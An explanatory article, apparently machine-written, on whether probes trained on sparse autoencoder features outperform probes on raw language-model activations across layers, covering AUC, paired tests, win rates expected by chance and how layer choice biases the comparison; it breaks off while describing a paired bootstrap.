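# Comparing sparse autoencoder features with raw activations across layers: statistical tests, mixed results and multiple comparisons

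## Background: probes, sparse autoencoders, layers and significance tests

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and uses them to compute the next word. To find out what information the activations carry, researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the text from them, such as whether an email is spam or a sentence is grammatical. Since 2023, many have also used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), auxiliary networks that re-express the activations as a much longer list of numbers, called features. Nearly all of these are zero, and the few that are not often seem to match recognisable concepts. Researchers can test whether a probe works better on SAE features or on raw activations at each of a model's dozens of layers, and the answer often changes from one layer to another. Interpreting these mixed results takes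 some knowledge of both the models and statistics.

### Layers and the residual stream

Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model starts with one vector per token, the embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector; both add to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, give the update in a form equivalent to

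hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + aₗ + mₗ

where hₗ is the vector that goes into layer l, aₗ is the output of the attention part and mₗ the output of the MLP. The running total h is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. The raw activations at a layer are simply the value of this total, for one token, at that point in the stack.

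Each layer adds its output to the stream, so information stays there unless a later layer removes it. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gemma Scope* that a single attention or MLP output is also usually small compared with the whole stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that the relative size of each layer's contribution drops sharply around the middle of the model and stays low until the last few layers. Neighbouring layers therefore hold similar vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports values above 0.95 between successive layers in some late stretches, such as layers 23 to 28 in one case.

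Two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.95 still differ by about 32% of that length, so a probe may do better at one layer than at the next. There is also evidence that layers partly cancel each other's contributions. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) compares what adjacent layers add, rather than the totals, and finds an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. A property that is strong at one layer may therefore be weaker at the next.

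### Probes and AUC

The usual probe is logistic regression. Given an activation vector x, it computes the probability that the example is positive (that the email is spam) as

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where w holds one weight for each entry of x and b is a constant. Training consists of finding the w and b that give high probabilities to the correct labels on a set of training examples. Since x has thousands of entries and the training set may have only a few hundred examples, a probe can fit its training data perfectly and still fail on new text. Researchers therefore add a penalty on large weights. An L2 penalty, on the squares of the weights, shrinks all of them; an L1 penalty, on their absolute values, pushes many of them to exactly zero. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a study of 113 datasets, used L2 for raw probes and L1 for SAE probes.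 They took the activations at the last token of each text, where the model has already processed everything before it.

They scored each probe on separate test examples by its AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one. Suppose three spam emails score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two ordinary emails score 0.6 and 0.2. The spam email scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one spam and one ordinary email, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off above which an email counts as spam.

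### Sparse autoencoders and SAE probes

Two formulas describe an SAE. In slightly simplified notation, the version that McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, use is

f = σ(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df + c

The encoder, in the first line, turns the activation vector x into a code f with many more entries than x. Each entry of f is one SAE feature. The function σ sets most of these entries to zero. In the JumpReLU design, for instance, each entry has its own threshold, and values below it become zero. The decoder, in the second line, rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original vector as a weighted sum of the few columns of D whose entries in f are not zero. Training uses no labels and reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while penalising the number of non-zero entries in f.

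Researchers rarely train new SAEs for a probing study. Lieberum and colleagues released SAEs for every layer of two Gemma 2 models, one with 26 layers and one with 42. These SAEs have from about 16,000 features to, at selected layers, a million. McDougall and colleagues did the same for Gemma 3 models of five sizes. With these collections, researchers can run a layer sweep, which repeats the same probing experiment at many layers. Each layer has its own SAE, so the quality of the SAE varies along with the layer. SAEs at different layers still represent some of the same concepts. When McDougall and colleagues pooled features from several layers to initialize a multi-layer model, they kept picking features that represented roughly the same concept.

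An SAE probe usually works on a small selection of features. For each feature i, Kantamneni and colleagues computed

sᵢ = | average of fᵢ over positive examples − average of fᵢ over negative examples |

on the training set. They kept the k features with the largest sᵢ and fitted a logistic regression to those alone, mostly with k at 16 or 128. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, adopted the rule with k = 1,024 and noted its weakness: features do not share a scale. A feature that swings erratically between 0 and 50 can show a larger gap between classes than one that moves cleanly from 0 to 1 whenever the concept appears, though the latter is the better predictor. Rescaling the features mends this, and by their account it helps when k is below 32 and is unnecessary above that.

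### Why the comparison could go either way

An SAE loses information. It computes the code f from x alone, so f cannot contain anything about the label that x lacks, and the reconstruction is never exact. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), a JumpReLU SAE with about 160 active features per token explained 85% of the variance in the activations at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Keeping only k features discards more information. With plentiful labelled data, a raw probe can find the useful direction by itself and should outperform a probe on SAE features.

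Experiments on artificial data support this. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built activations from features they had specified, so the correct answers were known. Logistic regression on those activations, with two million samples, reached an average F1 of 0.974 (F1 combines the share of positives found with the share of positive predictions that are correct; 1 is perfect). The best SAE reached about 0.88. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) explains why a probe would be expected to outperform a single SAE feature. The probe has the labels and can combine all 256 dimensions of that model's representation, while the SAE learned its features without labels.

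However, the argument from lost information is weaker than it looks, because it concerns the best possible classifier and a logistic regression is far from that. Because the encoder is non-linear, a linear probe on its output can draw boundaries that a linear probe on x cannot.

SAE features have a better chance of outperforming raw activations when labelled data are scarce. With ten labelled emails and thousands of dimensions, many directions separate spam from the rest by accident, and a probe trained on raw activations has little evidence for which of them will work on new emails. If an SAE feature already responds to spam, ten emails may be enough to identify it. The same reasoning applies to shifted data, where the test examples differ in kind from the training examples. A feature that tracks the concept itself should transfer better than a direction that fits the peculiarities of one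 dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues started from this hypothesis and extended it to unbalanced classes and wrong labels.

The case for SAE probes depends on the features being good, which is open to doubt. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) points out that an SAE computes its code in a single pass, which only approximates the best sparse code. The error is largest when concepts are correlated or nested. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts frozen at random values or kept close to them. These scored 0.69 on a test of probing with few features, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance, so even a real advantage for an SAE probe would not prove that the SAE had found the model's own concepts.

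### The statistical terms

Suppose the SAE probe's AUC is 0.010 higher than the raw probe's on one dataset at one layer. Another sample of test examples would give a somewhat different difference in AUC. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically varies between such samples. Here it depends on whether the comparison is paired, meaning that both probes are scored on the same test examples.

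In a *paired comparison*, both methods face the same examples, and the analysis works on the difference between them. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of that difference as

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · r)

where r is the correlation between the two scores. Emails that are hard for one probe tend to be hard for the other, so r is usually positive and the last term reduces the noise. If each AUC has a standard error of 0.020 and r is 0.9, the difference has a standard error of 0.009. An analysis that ignored the pairing would put it at 0.028. For the SAE question, the quantity to study in each cell (one dataset at one layer) is therefore the paired difference, the SAE probe's score minus the raw probe's.

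The *null hypothesis* is the assumption that a test is used to challenge, usually that an effect is zero. Here, the null hypothesis is that the SAE probe and the raw probe have the same true AUC.

A *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the observed one, if that hypothesis and every other assumption of the analysis were correct. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) stress in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that these assumptions include that nobody chose the result for presentation because of its p-value. If two probes differ by 0.010 with a standard error of 0.009, the p-value is about 0.26. This means that two equally good probes would show a gap at least this large, in either direction, about a quarter of the time. It does not mean that the two probes have a 26% chance of being equally good.

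A 95% *confidence interval* is the range of true values that a test at the 5% level would not reject. Over many valid uses, 95% of these intervals contain the true value. In the example, the interval is 0.010 ± 1.96 × 0.009, or roughly −0.008 to +0.028, so the data are compatible with anything from a small loss to a sizeable gain from using SAE features. The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* reports that people make fewer mistakes with intervals than with significance tests, though many still overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

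A *false positive* is a statistically significant result where no real difference exists. With the customary cut-off of p ≤ 0.05, this happens in 5% of tests where there is no real difference. A sweep over thirty such cells would therefore yield 1.5 false positives on average, so statisticians use error rates that cover whole groups of tests, such as the family-wise error rate and the false discovery rate.

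*Power* is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists. If the SAE probe's true advantage is 0.010 and the standard error is 0.009, the power is only about 20%, so about four in five such experiments would miss the gain. Without pairing, the power would be about 6%, barely more than the false positive rate.

### A grid of mixed results

Tyagi and Heimersheim remark that the best layer for a given concept is not known in advance, which is a good reason to run a sweep. The sweep produces a grid like this one, which uses invented numbers. Each cell holds a paired difference in AUC, and a plus sign means the SAE probe did better.

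| Dataset | Layer 5 | Layer 12 | Layer 19 | Layer 26 | Layer 33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | −0.012 | +0.004 | +0.009 | +0.006 | −0.003 |
| Film reviews | −0.020 | −0.008 | +0.003 | +0.005 | −0.006 |
| Grammar | −0.031 | −0.022 | −0.014 | −0.017 | −0.025 |
| News topic | +0.002 | +0.006 | +0.011 | +0.008 | +0.004 |
| Toxic comments | −0.009 | +0.012 | +0.021 | +0.015 | −0.002 |
| Programming language | −0.004 | −0.001 | +0.002 | −0.003 | −0.005 |
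| Average | −0.012 | −0.002 | +0.005 | +0.002 | −0.006 |

Whether this grid appears to favour SAE features depends on how the results are summarised. At layer 19, the SAE probe is ahead on five of the six datasets. Over the whole grid, it is ahead in 14 of 30 cells, and its average difference from the raw-activation probe is −0.002. Averaging each dataset's results across layers gives three datasets in favour of SAE features and three against. How much weight each summary deserves depends on whether anyone chose layer 19 before seeing the results, how much of each cell is noise, and whether thirty cells from six datasets count as thirty pieces of evidence or closer to six.

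## What it means to say that SAE features outperform raw activations

Saying that SAE features outperform raw activations can mean at least five different claims. The same grid of results can support some of them and refute others, so it helps to decide which claim to test before counting wins.

### Five claims

Let R(l) be the raw probe's AUC at layer l, averaged over the datasets, and S(l) the SAE probe's. The claims are:

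- *Fixed layer*: S(l) is above R(l) at one layer that the researchers named before they saw any scores.
- *Average layer*: the average of S(l) − R(l) over all layers in the sweep is above zero.
- *Own best layer*: the highest value of S, at whatever layer it occurs, is above the highest value of R.
- *Some layer*: S(l) is above R(l) at one or more layers, no matter which.
- *Added method*: someone who already has raw probes gets better results after adding SAE probes to the options.

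The following AUCs are invented, and for the moment they contain no noise.

| | Layer 10 | Layer 20 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam, raw probe | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Spam, SAE probe | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Grammar, raw probe | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Grammar, SAE probe | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Average, raw probe | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| Average, SAE probe | 0.76 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The fixed-layer claim is true at layer 20, where the SAE probe wins by 0.01, but false at layers 10 and 30. The average-layer claim is false, since the mean difference over the three layers is −0.04. The own-best-layer claim is also false, because the SAE probe peaks at 0.89 and the raw probe at 0.92. The some-layer claim is true because of the result at layer 20. The added-method claim is also true, because a team that could pick any probe at any layer for each dataset would raise its spam score from 0.94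 to 0.97 and keep its raw probe for grammar, an average gain of 0.015.

Small changes in the scores can produce other combinations of wins and losses. If the SAE probe scored 0.90 instead of 0.81 on grammar at layer 20, it would win on the own-best-layer claim, by 0.935 to 0.92, but still lose on the average-layer claim, by 0.025.

If SAE features outperform raw activations at a fixed layer, on average across layers, or when each method uses its own best layer, then they also outperform them at some layer. This follows in the best-layer case because the SAE probe's peak score exceeds the raw probe's score at every layer, including the layer where the SAE probe peaks. The some-layer claim is therefore the weakest of these four, and when scores are noisy, a sweep over enough layers will often find one that supports it even if the two methods are equally good.

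The added-method claim depends on how the team chooses between probes, which the table doesn't show. An extra option can hurt only if the team chooses the wrong probe, which can happen because it has to choose using validation data, labelled examples set aside for the purpose. If the SAE probe at layer 30 happened to score best on the validation data for grammar, the team would choose it. The grammar score would then fall from 0.90 to 0.82, and the average gain of 0.015 would become a loss of 0.025.

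Which claim matters depends on the use. The fixed-layer claim matters when the layer is already set, for example by which SAEs are available. For Llama 3.3 70B, Tyagi and Heimersheim used a released SAE for layer 50 and probed the model there. An engineer who can probe any layer cares more about the own-best-layer or added-method claim. The average-layer claim is about SAEs as a general way of representing activations, and few engineers would need it, because they deploy a probe at a specific layer.

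One study can make more than one of these comparisons. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) trains probes for 26 legal factors on three models, at about one-quarter, one-half and three-quarters of the way through each. It directly compares four kinds of probe input at the middle layer, which is a fixed-layer comparison. It also reports each factor's highest AUC across the three layers, measured on the test data. These maxima are relevant to the own-best-layer claim, with a separate best layer for each factor, and the inputs could rank differently on them than at the middle layer.

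### A test of SAE probes as an added method

Kantamneni and colleagues focused their study on the added-method claim. They used 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels and deliberately included hard tasks. The tasks include judging whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page, whether one statement follows logically from another, and whether a place is in Manhattan. The texts run from 5 to 1,024 tokens, and the test sets average 1,945 examples. The main model was Gemma 2 9B.

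On the raw activations they trained five kinds of classifier:

1. logistic regression;
2. PCA regression, which first compresses the activations to the directions along which they vary most;
3. k-nearest neighbours, which goes by the labels of the most similar training examples;
4. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
5. a multilayer perceptron, which is a small neural network.

They tried ten settings of each. Their six SAE probes used only logistic regression, with one of three SAEs (of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million features) and either 16 or 128 selected features.

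They called the design a "quiver of arrows", in which each probing method is an arrow. For each dataset, they picked the arrow with the highest validation AUC and recorded its AUC on the test set. They did this once with the raw probes alone and once with the SAE probes added. The result for the dataset is

Δ = test AUC of the pick from raw and SAE probes − test AUC of the pick from raw probes only

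The probe is chosen using the validation data, and the test data are used only to score that choice. Someone choosing a probe for real work must also choose before seeing the examples it will be used on.

In standard conditions, with up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the rule picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. On the other 99 tasks, the rule picked the same probe from both quivers, so Δ was exactly zero. The average change over all tasks is therefore about an eighth of the average change on those 14. A quiver result near zero can mean that SAE probes perform like raw probes, or that the rule rarely picks them.

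Kantamneni and colleagues had expected this result with plentiful data, so they then made the conditions harder in four ways.

| Regime | What they varied | How they compared the methods |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 examples | Quiver |
| Unbalanced classes | 19 shares of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Quiver |
| Wrong labels | 11 shares of flipped training labels, from 0 to 50% | Raw logistic regression against one SAE probe |
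| Shifted data | 8 datasets with test texts of a different kind | Raw logistic regression against one SAE probe |

The quiver method was not used in the tests with wrong labels or shifted data because it needs validation examples that resemble the test examples. With corrupted validation labels, its choice of probing method would have been arbitrary.

SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of the four regimes. With only a few training examples, most methods reach a perfect validation AUC, and the researchers broke these ties in favour of the SAE probes, so the selection rule did not ignore them. At the smallest training sizes, the test therefore came close to a direct comparison between an SAE probe and one trained on raw activations, and the SAE probe still did not help.

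Logistic regression on raw activations did better on shifted data. One SAE feature identified the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 on French translations of the texts, and it did not respond to the French phrase at all. This counts against the idea that a feature tracks a concept wherever it appears, at least for SAEs trained mostly on English.

The researchers also compared the best SAE probe with the raw probes directly, without the quiver, and the SAE probe had the lower average in every regime. They repeated everything except the shifted-data tests with Llama 3.1 8B and got similar results, although the SAE probes did clearly better on a few datasets. For the layers they used, both the test of the added-method claim and the direct comparison gave evidence against SAE features.

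### How the layer and the SAE settings were chosen

Kantamneni and colleagues take all their main results from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, which they chose because the raw probes did best there. They looked at scores before choosing the layer, so this isn't a fixed-layer comparison. It isn't an own-best-layer comparison either, because they selected the best layer only for the raw probes.

The choice favours raw activations because the raw probes peak at layer 20, while the SAE probes may peak at another layer. The difference S − R at layer 20 therefore cannot exceed the difference between the two peaks. If the SAE probes had won at layer 20, they would also have won on the own-best-layer claim, but their loss at layer 20 does not settle that claim. In the invented table, the raw probe peaks at layer 30, where the SAE probe trails by 0.05, even though the gap between the peaks is only 0.03 and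 the SAE probe leads at layer 20.

The researchers chose their SAEs using test scores, which favoured the SAE probes over the probes on raw activations. Gemma Scope offers many SAEs for layer 20, which differ in width (the number of features) and in L0 (the average number of features active per token). The researchers trained probes on all of them, for many values of k, and compared their average test AUC. Higher L0 and higher k gave better probes, and width hardly mattered, so they took the SAE with the largest L0 at each of the three widths. They acknowledge that this leaks a little information from the test data into the design, and they kept three widths partly to base fewer decisions on test scores. The leak is probably small, because a few settings chosen on an average over 113 datasets cannot be fitted closely to any one of them.

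The leak helped the SAE probes, so it cannot explain why they did worse, and it makes the negative result slightly stronger. The choice of layer is the more serious bias because it could explain part of the gap.

Tyagi and Heimersheim later used the same layer, training both their raw and SAE spam probes for Gemma 2 9B after layer 20. They explained that it was the best layer for the earlier study's baselines. Because the earlier study chose that layer from the scores of raw probes, the choice may favor raw activations in both studies.

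### The same-layer objection

The study's two lead authors, Subhash and Josh, summarised it on the forum LessWrong in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*. A commenter replied that even an ideal SAE, one that had found every feature of the model and lost no information, might do badly in this test.

The commenter's main complaint was that the study used one layer for all tasks. A model might represent some concept with a few features at layer 12 and no longer do so at layer 20. An SAE probe restricted to k features would then have little information about the concept at layer 20. A raw probe would also do worse there, but by less, because it can add up many directions that are each weakly related to the concept, and some of the five raw methods can also draw curved boundaries.

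The commenter gave two further reasons unrelated to the choice of layer. The model may not represent some properties, such as logical entailment, in a simple form at any layer. Other properties may combine many basic features, too many for a probe with a small k to capture.

To fix this, the commenter proposed a larger quiver containing every method at each of a range of layers. The respondent accepted the point in principle and agreed that using a single layer "favours probes somewhat over SAEs", but would "be surprised if it made a big difference".

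Neither side offered measurements, and the published results settle only part of the disagreement. Kantamneni and colleagues found that on almost all datasets the SAE probe kept improving as k grew. This is consistent with the commenter's view that concepts are spread over many features at layer 20, but it does not show whether the layer causes this or whether these concepts would be equally spread out at every layer.

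SAE features can do worse than raw activations even when a poor choice of layer cannot be the cause. *SynthSAEBench* uses artificial activations that contain the target features by construction, with no layers to choose between, yet the best SAE still fell well short of raw probes. The raw probes, one for each of the 4,096 most frequent features, had a mean AUC of 0.9999. They had plentiful data, though, so the result is little evidence of how the two methods compare when data are scarce.

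The proposed remedy would test the added-method claim more fairly, but it would also make it harder to choose the best probe. With five layers, the quiver would grow from 11 candidate probes to 55, and the choice among them would rest on about 205 validation examples, the fifth of the 1,024 training examples that the researchers set aside. With more candidates, a mediocre probe is more likely to score well on the validation data by luck, and the test score of the chosen probe may fall. A larger quiver might therefore show no gain even if SAE probes were better at some layers. Also reporting the own-best-layer comparison, which uses validation data to choose one layer for each method, would show whether SAE probes had no advantage or the larger quiver had hidden it. The *SAE Probes Benchmark* on PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, makes such a test easier to run because it applies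 the study's tasks to any SAE that the SAELens library can load.

### Pooling and the strength of the baseline

All five claims also depend on how the raw probe is set up, most clearly on which tokens it uses. A probe that uses only the last token relies on the model having gathered the relevant information there. A probe can instead pool, combining the activations from all the tokens of the text.

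Pooling was central to an earlier result in favour of SAE features. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained classifiers to recognise harmful prompts about biological weapons, work they describe as preliminary in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. They used the middle layer of each of two models, an 18-layer research model and Claude 3 Sonnet, so they tested a fixed-layer claim on a single task. For the SAE classifier they used max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value in the prompt.

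With max-pooling, SAE features did as well as raw activations or slightly better on prompts written by a language model. Raw activations did better on a set labelled "human". The largest gap was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, a way of writing data as a string of letters and digits, where the SAE classifier reached an AUC of 0.96 and the raw one 0.90. The team had tailored its SAEs to the task by training them on extra biology text, which improved the SAE classifier on every set except the "human" one.

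They also tried combining the two inputs. The residual of an SAE is the part of the activation vector that it fails to reconstruct. Where SAE features did worse than raw activations, adding the predictions of a classifier trained on the residual closed the gap. Combining the inputs is a stronger way to add a method than the quiver, because one classifier uses both sources and nobody has to choose between them.

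Bricken and colleagues max-pooled the raw activations as well as the SAE features, taking the highest value in each dimension across tokens. Kantamneni and colleagues object that this puts the raw probe at a disadvantage. An SAE feature often stands for something recognisable, so its highest value shows how strongly that thing appeared anywhere in the text. A single dimension of the residual stream usually has no such meaning, and a vector that combines the highest values from different tokens may correspond to nothing in the model.

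As a better baseline they trained an attention-pooled probe. For a text with activation vectors x₁, x₂, … it computes

score = Σₜ αₜ (v · xₜ), where αₜ = exp(q · xₜ) / Σₛ exp(q · xₛ)

The vector v measures how much each token looks like a positive example, as in an ordinary probe. The vector q determines the weights αₜ, which add up to 1 and set how much each token counts. The probe learns both vectors, so it can find the relevant tokens by itself.

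The share of datasets on which SAE probes won changed with each step:

| SAE probe | Raw probe | SAE win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled, 128 features | Last token | 19.6% |
| Pooled or last token, chosen on validation data | Attention-pooled or last token, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

The paper describes these as results for 60 randomly chosen datasets, but its appendix table lists 46. The percentages match 1, 9 and 4 datasets out of 46, and none of them matches a whole number of datasets out of 60. The seemingly large rise and fall in the percentages comes from an increase of only eight datasets, followed by a decrease of five.

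Some rows of the appendix table show how this happens. The SAE in these rows is the denser of the two in the table, with about 408 active features per token.

| Property | Raw, last token | SAE, max-pooled | Raw, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.722 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Place in Manhattan | 0.780 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Digestive disease | 0.618 | 0.686 | 0.655 |
| Physical common sense | 0.885 | 0.790 | 0.903 |

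On hate speech and Manhattan, the SAE probe's apparent advantage came from using the whole text, and the raw probe did better once it used the whole text too. On digestive diseases, the SAE probe kept its lead. The max-pooled SAE probe had a higher test score than the last-token raw probe on 11 of the 46 datasets. Two of those leads were 0.005 or less, which may be why the paper counts only nine. The SAE probe scored above both raw probes on six datasets.

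A single attention-pooled probe isn't the strongest baseline either. In *Attention Probes*, the research group EleutherAI compared ways of pooling raw activations. Averaging over tokens outperformed using the last token on one collection of datasets but did worse on another. Attention probes with a single set of weights, like the one above, gave mixed results against averaging, while probes with eight sets mostly outperformed it. The averaging probe's accuracy also depended on the algorithm used to train it. No pooling method is best on every dataset, which is a reason to use validation data to choose one for each dataset, as Kantamneni and colleagues did in their last comparison.

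In some papers, the "baselines" are older SAEs rather than raw activations. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tests a new SAE design on the same 113 datasets, at layers 12 and 20, and finds it only marginally better than older SAEs. Even a larger improvement would have supported none of the five claims, since the older SAEs might themselves perform worse than probes on raw activations.

### The win rate to expect by chance

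A win rate should be judged against 50% only when one SAE probe is compared with one raw probe and ties are impossible. In practice, ties are common. In the appendix table just described, the max-pooled SAE probe and the last-token raw probe have the same AUC to three decimals on nine of the 46 datasets, mostly because both are at or near 1. With that many ties, two equally good probes would each win about 40% of the time.

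The number of competitors matters more. Suppose one SAE probe faces the best of m raw probes, and all m + 1 are equally good, so that only luck separates their scores. Each is as likely as any other to come first, so the SAE probe wins with probability

1 / (m + 1)

If an SAE probe is compared with the best of five raw probes, and all six are equally good, the SAE probe has a 1/6 chance (about 17%) of scoring highest on a given dataset, so it would lose on about five datasets out of six.

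In an earlier post, Subhash and Josh worked at layer 20 with a smaller collection of datasets. They reported that SAE probes outperformed the best of five raw methods 27% of the time, and 35% of the time with fewer than 34 training examples. They concluded that SAE probes were a useful addition to the toolkit. These figures look like a modest success if the standard is 17%, the rate expected if all six methods were equally likely to win, but like a defeat if the standard is 50%.

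The right chance rate lies somewhere between 17% and 50%. It is above 17% because the five raw methods were not equal or independent competitors. Logistic regression was the best of them most of the time, and all five work from the same activations and tend to fail on the same examples. Selection complicates the comparison further, because the authors picked the best raw method by its test AUC, which helped the raw side, and chose the SAE that won most often on the test data, which helped the SAE side.

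Even a win rate above chance would not have established the authors' conclusion, because a practitioner can't benefit from an SAE probe that is better on a quarter of datasets without knowing which quarter. The authors ran into this problem when they expanded the work. SAE probes had seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but the comparison had taken the highest test AUC among the methods, and adding a method can never lower that maximum. When they chose by validation AUC instead, they could not reliably tell which probe was better, and they decided that their earlier successes had probably been luck. They then added a note to the first post withdrawing its conclusion.

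The selection rule picked an SAE probe from the quiver on 14 of 113 tasks. The quiver held six SAE probes and five raw ones. By the same reasoning, if all 11 had been equally good and their errors unrelated, the rule would have picked an SAE probe 6 times in 11, or on about 62 tasks. But the six SAE probes resemble one another, and if they behaved like a single method, the figure would be 1 in 6, or about 19 tasks. The actual count is below both, so the SAE probes were weaker than the typical raw method even on the validation data.

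## How uncertain a single comparison at one layer is

A win rate counts AUC leads of 0.002 and 0.05 equally. To judge whether the lead in a single comparison is meaningful, a reader needs to know how much it would change if someone repeated the experiment, and that depends on what differs between the two runs.

### Five sources of variation

In a cell that compares an SAE probe with a raw probe for spam at layer 20, for example, a second run could differ from the first in at least five ways.

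| What changes | How to measure its effect |
|---|---|
| Test examples | Use a formula or resampling on the scores from a single run |
| Training examples | Retrain both probes on new samples of training data |
| Probe initialisation | Retrain the probes from several random starting points |
| SAE training seed | Train several SAEs that differ only in their random seed |
| Prompt wording | Put the same examples into several templates |

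An ordinary error bar comes from one set of test scores and covers only the first row. The other four rows require extra training or data.

The sources of uncertainty vary in size from study to study. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has a single best solution, so its starting point hardly matters, while a small neural network can reach different solutions from different starting points. The choice of training examples matters most when there are few of them. The style of the prompts can even change which method performs better, as it did in the Anthropic study of bioweapons prompts.

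The SAE's seed, which sets its random starting weights and often the order of its training data, has a large effect on the features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) cites earlier work by Paulo and Belrose in which two SAEs trained on the same Llama 3 8B data shared only about 30% of their features. Probing scores can still be stable, because a different set of features may carry the same information.

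When the sources of error are independent, their variances add. Suppose test examples contribute a standard error of 0.020 to the paired difference, training examples 0.015 and the SAE seed 0.010. The total standard error is √(0.020² + 0.015² + 0.010²), or 0.027. Averaging over five SAEs divides only the seed's variance by five, which lowers the total to 0.025.

### The standard error of one AUC

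For the test examples there is a simple formula. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give the standard error of an AUC of A, measured on n₊ positive and n₋ negative examples, as

SE = √( [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ n₋) )

Q₁ is the probability that two random positives both score higher than one random negative, and Q₂ the probability that one random positive scores higher than two random negatives. They are needed because each example takes part in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Both depend on how the scores are distributed, but Hanley and McNeil found that the shape of the distribution makes little difference to the standard error. They therefore suggest values that follow from A alone:

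Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

For an AUC of 0.90 on 50 positives and 50 negatives, Q₁ is 0.818 and Q₂ is 0.853. The numerator of the variance is 0.090 + 49 × 0.0082 + 49 × 0.0426 = 2.58. Dividing by 2,500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.032, so the 95% interval for the AUC runs from about 0.84 to 0.96. If the 2,500 pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.006. In Hanley and McNeil's own example, which is about the same size, a reader rated scans of 109 patients, 51 of them abnormal, and reached an AUC of 0.893 with a standard error of 0.032.

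The symmetric interval is unreliable when the AUC is close to 1. At an AUC of 0.98, the same 100 examples give a standard error of 0.014 and an interval that ends at 1.008, but an AUC cannot exceed 1. Hanley and McNeil's rule of thumb uses the number of independent pairs that would give the same standard error, A(1 − A)/SE², where A is the AUC and SE is the standard error. The interval is considered untrustworthy if fewer than five of those pairs would be expected to be ranked wrongly. The expected number is 8.7 at an AUC of 0.90 and 1.9 at 0.98. Many probing datasets are easy enough to produce AUCs near 0.98, so the interval is often untrustworthy by this rule.

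### What pairing buys

If the two probes had separate test sets and each AUC estimate had a standard error of 0.032, the difference between the estimates would have a standard error of 0.045. With a shared test set and a correlation of 0.8 between the estimates, the formula for paired differences gives a standard error of 0.020.

An SAE probe that beats the raw-activation probe by 0.01 in such a cell is therefore ahead by half a standard error. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.03 to +0.05, and the p-value is about 0.62, so the win can't be distinguished from noise.

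Halving the standard error takes four times as many test examples. With the same AUC and correlation, detecting a true lead of 0.01 with 80% power takes about 1,600 positives and 1,600 negatives. A balanced test set of 1,945 examples, the average size in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, would give a standard error of about 0.005 for the difference, so an observed lead of 0.01 would be just significant.

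Unpaired comparisons need many more cases. Hanley and McNeil calculate that detecting a rise in AUC from 0.900 to 0.925 with 80% power takes 960 positives and 960 negatives for each method, even with a one-sided test. They warn that these figures do not apply when both methods are tested on the same cases. Their second paper, *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), covers that situation and includes a table that converts the correlation between two sets of scores into the correlation between their AUCs. Software can now estimate the uncertainty of the difference in AUC directly from the test scores.

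### Three tests for paired probes

The most flexible method is the *paired bootstrap*, which imitates new test sets by drawing from the existing one. Robin, Turck and colleagues (2011), in *pROC*, a software package for comparing AUCs, implement it as follows:

1. Draw 50 positives and 50 negatives from the test set with replacement, so that some examples appear twice and others not at all.
2. Compute both probes' AUCs on this same draw, and subtract one from the other.
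3. Repeat this 2,000 times.
4. Take the standard deviation of the 2,000 differences as the standard error.
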